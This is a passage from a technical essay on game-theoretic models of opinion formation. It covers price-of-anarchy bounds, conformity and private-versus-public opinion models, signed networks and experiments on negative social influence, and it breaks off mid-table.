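where the second sum counts each pair once. Social cost counts each pair twice, because both people feel the gap. Social cost is therefore at least as large as the potential and at most twice as large. Since no opinions have a lower potential than the equilibrium, its social cost is at most twice the potential at the optimum, and so at most twice the optimal social cost.

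To derive the 9/8 bound, let A be the symmetric matrix with xᵀAx = Σ_i Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)². Minimizing the total cost gives (I + A)y = u for the optimum y, and having each agent minimize their own cost gives (I + ½A)x = u for the equilibrium x. The ½ comes from the externality, because the gap between two agents' opinions enters each agent's cost once and the total cost twice.

Because A is symmetric, any set of prejudices is a sum of perpendicular patterns of opinion (eigenvectors), each with its own eigenvalue λ, and the costs of the patterns add up without interfering. The same patterns serve for the equilibrium and the optimum, so we can compare the two costs one pattern at a time. If a pattern has size s in the prejudices and z in the opinions, it costs (z − s)² + λz². At the optimum z = s/(1 + λ), and the cost is

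s² λ/(λ + 1).

At equilibrium z = 2s/(λ + 2), and the cost is

s² (λ² + 4λ)/(λ + 2)².

Dividing the equilibrium cost by the optimal cost gives

(λ + 4)(λ + 1)/(λ + 2)² = 1 + λ/(λ + 2)².

Since (λ + 2)² equals 8λ + (λ − 2)², the last fraction is at most 1/8, with equality only when λ = 2. The price of anarchy for the whole group is a weighted average of these ratios, so it is at most 9/8.

For three people in a line, the patterns are (1, 0, −1) with λ = 2, (1, −2, 1) with λ = 6, and consensus, which has zero cost. Prejudices of (0, 1/2, 1) combine consensus with only the first pattern, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost reaches its maximum of 9/8. Prejudices of (0, 1, 0) combine consensus with only the second pattern, and the ratio is 35/32, or about 1.09.

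The loss is greatest when people care about agreement and about their prejudices to a similar degree. If both links in the line have weight w and the prejudices are again 0, 1/2 and 1, the price of anarchy is 1 + w/(2(1 + w)²). This is 9/8 at w = 1 and about 1.04 at both w = 10 and w = 1/10. When w is large, everyone ends up close to consensus, and when w is small, nobody minds the disagreement much. Any undirected network with at least one link can reach 9/8 if we scale its weights suitably and choose the worst prejudices.

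The bound of 9/8 also holds if people give different weights to their prejudices, and if some people never change their opinions. Replacing a person's prejudice with several disagreeing newspapers adds the same constant to the cost at equilibrium and at the optimum, as in the earlier example with two newspapers. This can only bring the ratio closer to 1.

### When influence runs one way

On directed networks the price of anarchy has no upper limit. Bindel and colleagues show this with a star network, where n − 1 people with prejudice 0 all listen to one admired person, who has prejudice 1 and listens to nobody. The admired person stays at 1, and each follower settles at 1/2 with a cost of 1/4 + 1/4, so the social cost is (n − 1)/2. If the admired person moved to 0, all the followers could stay at 0, and the social cost would be 1. The exact optimum is slightly lower, (n − 1)/(n + 1), so the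 price of anarchy is (n + 1)/2, or 51 in a group of 101.

Equilibrium can cost much more than the optimum even when nobody has a large audience. Bindel and colleagues also arrange people in a tree where everyone listens only to the person directly above. The person at the top has prejudice 1 and everyone else has prejudice 0. Opinions halve from one layer to the next, so below the top the cost per person falls by a factor of four with each layer. If everyone has four followers, the number of people grows by the same factor, and each layer below the top costs 2 in total. Ten such layers cost 20, while the optimum is at most 1. With eight followers each, the total cost grows like the cube root of the population.

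Equilibrium can cost far more than the best outcome even with two agents, if their prejudices differ in strength. Suppose agent 1 has prejudice 0 with weight 1 and listens to agent 2 with weight 1, while agent 2 has prejudice 1 with weight 0.01 and listens to nobody. In equilibrium, agent 1 holds opinion 1/2 and agent 2 holds opinion 1, for a total cost of 1/2. If both held opinion 0, the total would be 0.01. Agent 2 has no reason to move to 0, because that would raise its own cost from 0 to 0.01.

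The price of anarchy is bounded in directed Eulerian networks, where every agent listens to as many others as listen to it. Bindel and colleagues prove that it is at most Δ + 1 if all weights are 1 and no agent listens to more than Δ others. They do this by showing that the equilibrium cost equals the optimal cost of another network, in which disagreement carries extra weight, and then bounding the extra weight.

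In a directed cycle, where each person listens only to the next, the optimum doubles the total weight each person gives to others' opinions relative to their own prejudice. The three copiers with prejudices (1, 0, 0) settle at (4/7, 1/7, 2/7) if they weight their prejudice and their neighbour equally. Their social cost is 4/7 and the optimum is 1/2, a ratio of 8/7. The worst ratio is about 1.57 with 10 people and about 1.99 with 100, and it approaches 2 as the cycle grows.

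Bindel and colleagues left open whether any Eulerian network has a price of anarchy above 2. A small change to the cycle gives one that does. Suppose each person on a large ring listens to the next two people, and the prejudices rise and fall smoothly once around the ring. By the random-walk interpretation, a walker takes two moves on average before stopping, and each move covers 1.5 places on average, so a person's equilibrium opinion is close to the prejudice of somebody three places ahead. If neighbouring prejudices differ by a small amount g at some point on the ring, a person there has an opinion about 3g from their own prejudice, which adds 9g² to their cost, and about g and 2g from the opinions of the two people they listen to, which adds another 5g². If everyone kept their prejudice as their opinion, only the 5g² would remain, which is nearly optimal on a large ring. As the ring grows,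 the ratio approaches 14/5, or 2.8, just under the bound of 3. With 100 people it is about 2.7. When people listen in both directions, the pulls from ahead and behind mostly cancel, so opinions do not shift around the ring.

Chen, Chen and Lu (2016), in *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class*, relax the requirement of balance. They compare the total weight that agent i receives from others with the total weight it gives out, including the weight on its own prejudice. If every agent receives at most 1/(1 + ε) of what it gives out, the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/ε. In the standing example with attachment 1/2, agent 2 has the highest ratio of weight received to weight given out. It receives 1.25 and gives out 2, so ε is 0.6 and the bound is about 2.67, far above the actual 1.11. For networks in which everyone listens to d people and has d listeners, the bound is again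 d + 1.

Chen and colleagues also build a tree in which the price of anarchy grows without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the population, even though only a small fraction of the agents break the condition. Each agent has one or two followers, and those with two break the condition because they have nearly twice as much influence as it permits.

### Adding a link

In the star, the social cost is high because the admired person ignores the followers. If that person starts listening to just one of them, with a weight of 1, the admired person moves from 1 to 2/3 and all the followers move from 1/2 to 1/3. The social cost becomes 2n/9, so in a group of 101 it drops from 50 to about 22. If the admired person listens to all 100 followers, it drops to about 0.99.

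A new link adds a term to somebody's cost and removes none, so it can never lower the optimal social cost. It can lower the equilibrium cost, but only by moving the equilibrium. Bindel and colleagues show that the equilibrium cost can't fall by a larger factor than the original network's price of anarchy. On an undirected network, new links can therefore lower it by at most a ninth.

Adding links can also raise the social cost. If agents 1 and 3 at the ends of the line start listening to each other, the opinions become 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8, which are closer together than before. But the social cost rises from 0.375 to 0.469, because it now includes the disagreement between agents 1 and 3.

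Bindel and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the best set of k links to add, or the best people for a given media source to listen to, but the best weight for one particular link is easy to compute. In a directed network, if everyone starts listening to each person who listens to them, the cost of the new equilibrium is at most 9/4 of the original optimal cost. Adding these links at most doubles the disagreement terms, which gives a factor of 2, and the undirected bound gives the other 9/8.

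### Other penalties and several issues

The argument for a bound of 2 uses nothing special about squares. Bhawalkar, Gollapudi and Munagala (2013), in *Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games*, prove that the price of anarchy is at most 2 on undirected networks for any smooth convex penalty that treats gaps in either direction alike. If the penalty is the gap raised to a power α greater than 1, they find the exact worst case,

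((α − 1)^(α−1) / α^α) × (2^β − 1)^α / (2^β − 2), where β = α/(α − 1).

The bound on the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 1.188 for α = 1.5, 9/8 for α = 2 and 1.083 for α = 4, and it approaches 2 as α approaches 1. At α = 1, where the penalty is the plain distance, the ratio is unbounded. Suppose everyone in a group of three or more listens to everyone else and all have prejudice 0. If they all express the opinion 1, nobody gains by moving back alone, because that would mean moving away from at least two neighbours to get closer to one prejudice. The social cost of this equilibrium is positive, while the optimal cost is 0.

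Steeper penalties reduce the loss, as these figures suggest, but cannot eliminate it. *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2025) shows that for every smooth convex penalty, some network and some prejudices bring the price of anarchy to 2/(e ln 2), about 1.061, or arbitrarily close to it. For power penalties, the worst-case price of anarchy approaches this value as the exponent α grows, so penalties that rise faster than any power do no better.

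Their main subject is people who hold opinions on several related issues at once, so that one person's view on taxes can affect another's view on pensions. The exact values for powers are the same as with a single issue, provided that the two people in each pair incur the same cost from their disagreement. The bounds also hold when groups of friends choose their opinions together to minimise the group's total cost. Cooperation within groups does not improve the worst case because a group can act as one agent in a larger network, and the externality reappears between the groups.

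### Networks that change with opinions

People also choose whom to listen to. In another game from Bhawalkar and colleagues, each agent listens to the K others whose expressed opinions are closest to its own prejudice. The agent's cost is the sum of squared distances from these neighbours plus ρK times the squared distance from its prejudice, so its attachment is ρ/(1 + ρ). The network is directed because the person closest to you may be closer to somebody else.

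The price of anarchy nevertheless stays bounded if agents give more weight to their prejudice than to all their neighbours together (ρ > 1). For ρ = 1 + ε, it is at most (7 + ε)(2 + ε)/(ε(1 + ε)), whatever K is. The bound is 12 at ρ = 2 and about 1.85 at ρ = 11. If ρ is at most 1, the price of anarchy can be 1/ρ² or more, so at ρ = 0.1 it can be 100 or more. A star cannot form at high ρ because agents stop listening to someone whose opinion is far from their own prejudice when others with closer opinions are available.

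Some of these games have no equilibrium in which each agent settles on a single opinion. Let K and ρ be 1 and take the prejudices 0, 1/2 and 1 again. Agents 1 and 3 both listen to agent 2. If agent 2 listens to agent 1, the opinions move to 1/6, 1/3 and 2/3. Agent 3's opinion is now closer to agent 2's prejudice than agent 1's is, so agent 2 switches to agent 3. Once the opinions adjust, agent 1's is closer, and agent 2 switches back. The bounds of Bhawalkar and colleagues also cover equilibria in which agents choose their opinions at random, and those always exist.

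Caragiannis, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris (2017), in *Bounding the inefficiency of compromise in opinion formation*, keep this rule for choosing neighbours but change the cost. Each person's cost is the largest of the distances from their opinion to their prejudice and to their neighbours' opinions, so their best response is midway between the lowest and highest of these values. With one neighbour each, the price of anarchy is exactly 3. With k ≥ 3 neighbours each, it is between k + 1 and 4(k + 1), and even the best equilibrium can cost (k + 1)/3 times the optimum. The inefficiency probably depends on k because a person's own cost is a single distance however many neighbours they have, while the number of people whose cost they can affect grows with k.

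Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics and Convergences for Markov Coevolutionary Opinion Formation Games in Dynamic Social Networks*, make the choice of neighbours random, with closer opinions more likely to be chosen. A slight change in one opinion then changes the probabilities for the whole next network. Players gradually adjust their strategies in the direction that has been improving their payoffs. Chen and colleagues prove that such players either come close to an equilibrium at some point or keep their long-run average welfare within a bounded factor of the optimum. This guarantee is weaker than convergence because an approximate equilibrium need not last.

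In simulations, the ratio of social cost to the lowest possible social cost can be much lower than the worst case. Jiang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based Modeling*, simulated 50 agents who each listened to the five with the closest opinions and took their prejudices from Reddit comments on gun control and abortion. Some agents averaged, and a language model played the others, reading their neighbours' text and writing replies that a separate program scored on the opinion scale. Jiang and colleagues computed the ratio at each step, using the lowest social cost possible on the network at that step. It was 1.139 when all the agents averaged and 5.558 when the language model played all of them.

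The language-model groups were less polarised than the averaging groups. About half of the difference in cost came from agents drifting away from their original positions, and the rest from disagreement with neighbours. I would not call 5.558 a price of anarchy, because these agents were not minimising the cost that Jiang and colleagues calculated. Each agent's attachment to its prejudice was a random number used only in that calculation. The language model was also not given its agent's numerical prejudice, just an opening statement based on one of five broad positions, so some of the apparent drift may come from translating between numbers and text.

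### Does averaging determine the cost?

The same doubt applies to agents who do average. As the derivation from a squared penalty showed, adding any function of the other agents' opinions to an agent's cost does not change its behavior. The opinions follow the same path to the same equilibrium, but the social cost is different.

In the example of three people in a line, suppose that agent 3 enjoys disagreement between the other two, so that its cost includes −(x_1 − x_2)². Agent 1's cost likewise includes −(x_2 − x_3)². Neither agent can affect the gap it enjoys, so the equilibrium is still (1/4, 1/2, 3/4). The social cost used to count each squared gap twice, and the extra terms cancel one of those counts. The social cost is therefore now the potential function, which the equilibrium minimises, so the price of anarchy is 1. The old optimum of (1/3, 1/2, 2/3) now has a social cost of 5/18,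 compared with 1/4 at the equilibrium. The same change works on any undirected network of three or more people, because the extra term for each link can be given to somebody who is not part of it.

If the whole group puts a total weight of t on each gap, the price of anarchy in this example is (1 + t)²/(4t), which grows without limit as t increases. The plain cost has t = 2, because each gap counts once for the agent at each end of the link. If agents 1 and 3 also dislike the gap they are not part of, t is larger. The averaging rule alone therefore does not determine the price of anarchy.

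There is a good case for treating the plain quadratic cost as the natural one, and Bindel and colleagues speak of "natural payoffs". Each term measures the discomfort agents feel about their own position, and the cost includes only what is needed to produce averaging. Seeing people average their opinions gives no reason to think that some of them enjoy disagreement. If a modeller has to choose a payoff, it makes sense to choose one without unexplained extra terms.

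I think this answers the example with spiteful agents but not the general problem, because other payoffs are just as simple. One is the earlier payoff for matching the neighbours' average. Another divides each agent's cost by the total weight they give out, so that their weights add up to 1, as in the payoff with γ_i. Both are common ways to write the model, and in neither do agents care about disagreements between other people. The table shows the result of each version for the same three agents at the same equilibrium.

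| What the agents mind | Social cost at equilibrium | Lowest social cost | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from their prejudice and from each neighbour | 3/8 | 1/3 | 1.125 |
| The same, with each agent's weights adding up to 1 | 1/6 | 5/32 | 1.067 |
| Distance from their prejudice and from their neighbours' average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| As in the first row, but agents 1 and 3 enjoy the gap between the other two | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
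| As in the first row, but agents 1 and 3 dislike that gap, with a weight of 2 | 5/8 | 2/5 | 1.563 |

The 9/8 limit also depends on whether each person's weights are scaled to add up to 1. In the star of 101 people where the centre and each follower listen to each other with a weight of 1, the network is undirected, so the price of anarchy with the plain cost is at most 9/8. With scaled weights it is about 1.94, and it approaches 2 as the star grows. The centre has 100 neighbours, so dividing by its total weight makes its discomfort count for very little compared with the followers'. A planner would then want the centre to give way almost completely to the followers.

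To choose between these payoffs we need evidence other than opinions, such as how much people would pay each other to move. Under the plain cost, agent 2 would pay up to 5/144 for agent 1 to move from 1/4 to 1/3, and agent 1 would accept anything above 1/72, so they could agree on a payment. If agent 2 cares only about its neighbours' average, it would pay nothing, because agent 1's move would shift that average away from 1/2, where agent 2 wants it.

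## Other terms in the payoff: actions, public statements and hostile ties

The payoffs so far penalise disagreement with neighbours and departure from a prejudice. Any further squared penalty works in the same way. Suppose an agent chooses its opinion z to maximise

−½ Σ_k c_k (z − q_k)²,

where each q_k is a number that the agent cannot change at that moment, and c_k measures how much distance from it matters. Setting the slope to 0, as before, gives the best response Σ_k c_k q_k / Σ_k c_k. A new term therefore adds one more quantity to the weighted average, with a weight proportional to its coefficient, and shrinks all the other weights in the same proportion.

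Researchers have added terms to the payoff for a person's own action, other people's public statements, and the opposite of a disliked person's opinion.

### Opinions tied to actions

*Coevolutionary Dynamics of Actions and Opinions in Social Networks*, by Dehghani Aghbolagh and colleagues, gives each agent a yes-or-no action a_i, which is −1 or +1, as well as an opinion x_i between −1 and 1. Their example is spelling. Someone may write "center" because everyone around them does and still prefer "centre". Without prejudices, and when neither action has an advantage, the payoff is

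λ(1−β) S_i − ½β(1−λ) Σ_j w_ij (x_i − x_j)² − ½βλ (x_i − a_i)².

Here S_i is the total weight that agent i gives to neighbours who take the same action. The three terms are the coordination game from the messaging apps, the agreement game, and a penalty for acting against one's own opinion. The numbers λ and β, both between 0 and 1, set the importance of actions and of opinions. (The full model also lets people watch actions on a different network from the one on which they share opinions.)

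Take the action as given for a moment. The opinion then appears in two kinds of squared term. The neighbours' opinions have a total coefficient of β(1−λ) and the agent's own action has βλ. These add up to β, which cancels, so the best opinion is

x_i = (1−λ) Σ_j w_ij x_j + λ a_i.

To find the better action, compare the payoffs of −1 and +1 when the agent adjusts its opinion to fit each of them. Write m for the neighbours' mean opinion and A for their mean action. An agent that compromises between m and its action still pays ½βλ(1−λ)(a_i − m)². This is lower for +1 than for −1 by 2βλ(1−λ)m. On the coordination term, +1 is better by λ(1−β)A. The agent therefore chooses +1 if

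2βλ(1−λ) m + λ(1−β) A

is positive and −1 if it is negative. If it is exactly 0, the agent keeps its current action.

Suppose λ and β are both 1/2, the neighbours' mean action is −0.2 and their mean opinion is 0.55. Most of the neighbours, by weight, choose −1, but their mean opinion favours +1. By choosing +1, the agent loses 0.05 in the coordination term and gains 0.1375 in the other two. The net gain is 0.0875, so the agent goes against the majority and chooses +1. Its opinion becomes 1/2 × 0.55 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.775, which is higher than its neighbours' mean opinion because its own action pulls it toward +1.

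An agent's opinion in this model can jump in response to a tiny change in its neighbours' opinions, which never happens in the French-DeGroot model. With the same λ, β and mean action, the agent switches action when its neighbours' mean opinion falls below 0.2, and its own opinion drops from about 0.6 to about −0.4.

#### Where play leads

Dehghani Aghbolagh and colleagues prove that play converges if all agents have the same parameters, the weights are symmetric, every agent gives some weight to its own last action, and agents move one at a time with none left out for longer than some fixed period. The game then has a form of potential function. Each switch of action raises this function by at least a fixed amount, and the function has a maximum, so agents can switch only finitely many times. After the last switch, each agent's action works like a prejudice with an attachment of λ, and opinions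 converge to the only equilibrium that fits those actions. The same starting point can lead to different final actions if agents move in a different order.

A connected group can therefore stay divided even though nobody has a prejudice or dislikes anyone. Suppose the population consists of two groups, one acting +1 and the other −1, and every agent gives a share d of its weight to its own group. If d is more than 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which the two groups hold the opinions

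± λ / (1 − (1−λ)(2d−1)).

With λ = 1/2 and d = 0.8, these are about 0.71 and −0.71. Dehghani Aghbolagh and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for a population that starts out divided in this way to stay divided. At λ = β = 1/2, the condition is that every agent gives more than two thirds of its weight to its own group. The required share falls as people pay more attention to actions and less to opinions.

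Liang and colleagues give a condition under which the division ends. At the same parameter values, if members of one group give more than two thirds of their weight to each other and members of the other group give less than one third to each other, the second group switches to the first group's side. Full agreement, with everyone's action and opinion at +1 or everyone's at −1, is always an equilibrium.

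They also study agents who prefer to act differently from their neighbours, such as drivers choosing between two roads that can become congested. For these agents the coordination term changes sign, while opinions still attract each other, because drivers who avoid each other on the road may still trust each other's views of it. Play converges here too, but full agreement is no longer always an equilibrium. Everyone acts +1 and favours +1 only if

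(1−β)(1+α) < 2β(1−λ),

where α is the advantage of +1. With λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 and no advantage, the two sides are 0.2 and 0.8, so all the drivers can stay on one road, held there by each other's good opinion of it.

Such agents can also end up divided, but on a different kind of network. In an example with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.6, there are two groups of 15, and each agent has links only to members of the other group. The groups choose opposite actions, and under the opinion rule their opinions settle at about 0.54 and −0.54. At these values, a lasting division is guaranteed if nobody gives more than about 9% of their weight to their own group.

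#### Students and alcohol

The model also allows people to act against their own opinions, but only if λ is below 1/2. Above that, the action outweighs everything else in the opinion rule, so a person's action and opinion always have the same sign. This limit matters for the one comparison with data that Dehghani Aghbolagh and colleagues make, which uses a survey by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller. They surveyed 25 male and 25 female students at Princeton in September and again in December. At first, most students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought others were. By December the men had moved towards what they took to be the norm, while the women had mostly kept their private views and still took part in the drinking.

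The simulation shows the same pattern, with λ = 0.6 and an attachment to prejudice of 0.3 for men, and λ = 0.2 and an attachment of 0.8 for women. A man's own action therefore has 60% of the weight in his opinion and his initial opinion has 12%, while the corresponding weights for a woman are 20% and 64%. These choices largely build in the result. The simulation shows that the payoff can describe both reactions, but not that these weights are why men and women differed. Dehghani Aghbolagh and colleagues call for validation against data.

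### Private opinions and public statements

A public statement resembles an action, except that it can lie anywhere on the opinion scale. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions*, give each person a private opinion x_i and a public statement s_i. Nobody can see anyone else's private opinion. In each round, people first revise their private opinions in response to what others said:

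x_i(t+1) = (1−γ_i) [w_ii x_i(t) + Σ_{j≠i} w_ij s_j(t)] + γ_i u_i,

where the prejudice u_i is the initial private opinion. They then decide what to say:

s_i(t) = φ_i x_i(t) + (1−φ_i) q_i(t−1),

where q_i is the average of what the neighbours said in the previous round. The number φ_i measures resilience to the pressure to conform. If it is 1 for everyone, people say what they think and the model reduces to Friedkin-Johnsen.

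Ye and colleagues present these as rules, which they motivate with research on conformity. The recipe for squared penalties turns each of them into a best response. For the statement, the penalty is

φ_i (s − x_i)² + (1−φ_i)(s − q_i)²,

the discomfort of being dishonest plus that of standing out. Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity*, had already used exactly this payoff, with 1−φ_i as the degree of conformity. They gave no payoff for private opinions, which in their model follow plain averaging because people learn naively from what they hear. The penalty for the private opinion is therefore a reconstruction, obtained by working backwards from the rule of Ye and colleagues. The agent chooses its next private opinion z to minimise

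(1−γ_i) [w_ii (z − x_i(t))² + Σ_{j≠i} w_ij (z − s_j(t))²] + γ_i (z − u_i)².

The reconstruction needs two separate payoffs because the honesty penalty, which grows with the gap between an agent's statement and its private opinion, applies when the agent chooses what to say but not when it revises its opinion. With a single payoff for both choices, the penalty would also pull the private opinion towards the statement, as an action pulls on an opinion in the previous model. People who kept saying something they did not believe would come partly to believe it. The two models therefore differ on whether public behaviour changes private views, and an experimenter could test this by asking people to defend a position and later measuring their private opinions.

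#### What listeners cannot hear

Ye and colleagues prove that opinions converge if the network is strongly connected and aperiodic and everyone's γ and φ lie strictly between 0 and 1. Except for special starting opinions, everyone ends up saying something different from what they think. The final statements are closer together than the private opinions. In a simulation with 18 people, the range was 0.16 for the statements and 0.35 for the private opinions.

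If everyone feels the same pressure towards the group's average statement, the range of private opinions is exactly 1/φ times the range of statements, or five times as wide at φ = 0.2. Ye and colleagues suggest using such a bound to estimate hidden discontent, for example under an authoritarian government. The bound is weak when people differ in resilience. In the simulation, φ ran from 0.20 to 0.94, and the bound guaranteed only that private opinions covered a range of at least 0.163.

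Without prejudices, private opinions and statements reach the same consensus, but conformity changes how much each agent influences it. Buechel and colleagues show that if statements settle within each round before anyone revises a private opinion, an agent's influence on the consensus is proportional to π_i φ_i, its French-DeGroot influence times its resilience. In the running example, the influences are in the ratio 6 : 7 : 5. If agent 3 starts stating an opinion halfway between its own and its neighbours' average, the ratio becomes 6 : 7 : 2.5, and the consensus falls from 0.433 to 0.342.

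#### Asch's subjects

Ye and colleagues apply their model to Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which a subject judged the length of lines after seven other people, all working for Asch, had unanimously given a wrong answer. Asch interviewed the subjects afterwards and found that some had stood firm, some had come to doubt their own judgement, and others had gone along in public while privately sure that the group was wrong. Here 1 stands for certainty in the right answer and 0 for certainty in the wrong one. If the subject has a self-weight of 1/2 and feels pressure towards what the other seven say, the model gives these final values for illustrative parameters.

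| Type of subject | Attachment γ | Resilience φ | Private belief | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stood firm | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Doubted own judgement | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Went along in public only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

Ye and colleagues consider this a soft validation of the model. The evidence is very weak, because they inferred the parameters from Asch's descriptions of the same subjects, and two free parameters can produce almost any pair of outcomes. The model rules out only a subject who expresses more confidence in the right answer than they actually have.

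Buechel and colleagues allow for "counter-conforming" agents, who exaggerate their differences from their neighbours, by making the degree of conformity negative. With a degree of −0.5, someone who thinks 0.6 among neighbours who say 0.4 will state 0.7. The payoff still has a single peak because its two coefficients always add up to 1, but the dynamics can become unstable. For two agents who give each other weights of 0.4 and 0.2, opinions converge if both have a degree of conformity above −0.7 and diverge without limit if both are below it.

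### Hostile ties

Counter-conforming agents exaggerate their differences from everyone they listen to. Other models make the reaction depend on the neighbour, so that people approach their friends' opinions and reject those of people they dislike. Such a network is signed, meaning that w_ij is negative if i dislikes j. The absolute values of each agent's weights add up to 1. For a friend, the penalty is w_ij (x_i − x_j)² as before. For a disliked neighbour it is

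|w_ij| (x_i + x_j)²,

which is smallest when x_i = −x_j. By the usual recipe, this adds −x_j to the average with weight |w_ij|, so the best response is again Σ_j w_ij x_j, now with some negative weights.

This is signed averaging, which the control theorist Claudio Altafini studied in continuous time. *Differential Inequalities in Multi-Agent Coordination and Opinion Dynamics Modeling* (2016) writes his model as

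dx_i/dt = Σ_j (w_ij x_j − |w_ij| x_i).

The right-hand side is the slope of the agent's payoff, so each agent moves steadily uphill instead of jumping to the top.

#### Two camps or none

The outcome depends on whether the network is structurally balanced, meaning that it splits into two camps with friendly ties inside each and hostile ties between them (one camp may be empty). According to *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019), a network of three people who all have mutual ties is balanced if exactly one or all three of their ties are friendly. In a balanced network, reversing the sign of every opinion in one camp turns signed averaging into ordinary averaging. All opinions then converge to a common value c, so the original opinions converge to c in one camp and −c in the other.

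Suppose that in the standing example agents 1 and 2 are friends, and that they and agent 3 dislike each other. On a scale from −1 to 1, the three starting opinions are −1, −0.2 and 1. Reversing the sign of agent 3's opinion gives −1, −0.2 and −1, and averaging these with the influences 6/18, 7/18 and 5/18 as weights gives a consensus of −0.689. Agents 1 and 2 therefore end at −0.689, and agent 3 ends at 0.689 because its sign is reversed back. If all three were friends, they would agree on −0.133, which is 0.433 on the original scale.

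*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) reports that all opinions in Altafini's model go to 0, whatever their starting values, if the network is strongly connected but not balanced. For example, a network is not balanced if agent 1 is friends with agents 2 and 3, who dislike each other. Agent 1 can then agree with both only if all three are neutral. But if the three agents best respond simultaneously and put no weight on their own opinions, their opinions would generally keep jumping back and forth, as on the even ring.

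#### Opposite or merely different?

The penalty has some odd consequences. Two enemies who are both at 0 incur no penalty, although they agree completely, because 0 is its own opposite. An agent at −0.8 whose only neighbour is an enemy at 0.2 has a best response of −0.2, which moves it closer to the enemy. The model also requires a true neutral point, because the result of signed averaging, unlike that of ordinary averaging, depends on where we put the zero on the scale.

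The payoff could instead reward distance from an enemy by adding the ordinary squared gap rather than subtracting it. Suppose an agent has a friend at 0.4 with weight 3/4 and an enemy at 0.2 with weight 1/4. Signed averaging gives 3/4 × 0.4 − 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.25, close to the enemy. Rewarding distance divides this sum by 3/4 − 1/4, which gives 0.5, beyond the friend and further from the enemy. But if the enemies' total weight exceeds the friends', this payoff has no peak, and the agent goes to one end of the scale.

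The two versions are the same when players have only two actions, because differing from someone then means doing the opposite. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) studies this case, with a payoff that depends on friendly and hostile ties and on each player's own bias towards one action.

#### Do people move away from those they dislike?

Takács, Flache and Mäs (2014), in *Is there negative social influence?*, tested this in two experiments at the University of Groningen. Earlier studies had often shown people the views of a rival group together with those of more extreme members of their own group, so a shift in opinion could have been a move away from the rivals or towards the extreme members. Takács and colleagues showed each subject one other person's opinion at a time, without group labels. Subjects gave opinions from 0 to 100 on issues with no correct answer, saw the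 other person's opinion, rated how much they expected to like that person, and gave their own opinion again.

The first experiment produced 617 usable observations from 89 students. On average, subjects moved further towards the other person when their opinions were further apart, and the relationship was close to linear. A subject who began 50 points away was estimated to move about 10 points closer. Subjects who already agreed with the other person moved about 4 points away, but someone in full agreement can only move away.

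In the second experiment, 100 students interacted with real partners in 850 pairings. In some of these, Takács and colleagues tried to induce dislike by truthfully telling subjects if the partner had a different field of study, had acted selfishly in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by betraying the other), or had chosen to send an unfriendly message. The table shows how opinions changed after subjects first saw the partner's view.

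| | No attempt to induce dislike | Attempt to induce dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the partner | 34.7% | 33.0% |
| Did not change | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Moved away | 7.4% | 8.7% |

The average shifts in the two conditions did not differ significantly. Most subjects who moved away from their partner's opinion had started close to it, which is the opposite of what theories of negative influence predict. Large disagreements made subjects like their partners less, but subjects still moved towards their partners' opinions.

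The main weakness of the experiments is that subjects may not have disliked their partners. After seeing the partner's opinion, subjects in the dislike condition still gave an average rating of 56.6 out of 100, compared with 60.2 in the other condition, and only 26% of their ratings were below the midpoint. Takács and colleagues acknowledge that interacting anonymously through a computer may have suppressed emotions that matter elsewhere, and that hostility between groups might have a different effect. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (2016) is the journal version of the same two experiments, so it is not a replication. It adds that the manipulation lowered liking but may not have produced actual dislike.

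The results are stronger evidence against a reward for distance than against Altafini's penalty. On a scale from 0 to 100, his penalty would draw a subject at 10 who dislikes someone at 80 towards 20, the mirror image of 80, and Takács and colleagues would record this as a move towards the other person. A direct test of his penalty would compare each subject's new opinion with the mirror image of the disliked person's opinion. Liang and colleagues consider the evidence for negative influence limited, so in their model agents who avoid each other's actions still average each other's opinions.

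## What changes when the penalty is not squared

With a squared penalty, a neighbour's pull on an agent is its weight times its distance from the agent. Mei and colleagues consider this unrealistic and show that it leaves a group defenceless against manipulation. Suppose that agent 3 in the standing example stops listening to anyone and announces 10, while agents 1 and 2 are still at 0 and 0.4. Agent 1 moves to 3/4 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 10 = 2.8 and agent 2 moves to 5. Over further rounds both approach 10, and they would approach 1,000 if agent 3 announced that instead.

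More distant opinions do seem to shift people more in some settings. In the Groningen experiments on negative influence, subjects' shifts grew almost in proportion to the distance, as a squared penalty implies. But the scale stopped at 100, so the experiments could not test an opinion as extreme as 1,000. *Polarization on Social Media* reports that how far people moved towards opinions unlike their own depended on how similar they felt to the source. It also reports weak signs that people moved away when the disagreement was very large.

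### Changing the exponent

Mei and colleagues replace the square with a general power, so that agent i's cost is

Σ_j w_ij |x_i − x_j|^α,

where α is any positive number. At α = 2 this is the French-DeGroot cost. The pull of neighbour j is proportional to w_ij times the distance to the power α − 1. It therefore grows with distance if α is above 1 and fades with distance if α is below 1. At α = 1 distance has no effect, and the pull is just the weight. Mei and colleagues know of no widely accepted psychological theory that favours either side of 1, so they adopt α = 1 as the neutral choice.

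Agent 1 again faces opinions of 0.4, with weight 3/4, and 1, with weight 1/4. For α above 1, the two pulls cancel at the opinion z for which

(z − 0.4)/(1 − z) = (1/3)^(1/(α − 1)).

The table gives the best response for several exponents, and also shows what happens if agent 3 announces 10 instead of 1.

| Exponent α | Best response with agent 3 at 1 | Best response with agent 3 at 10 |
|---|---|---|
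| 4 | 0.65 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 3.91 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.80 |
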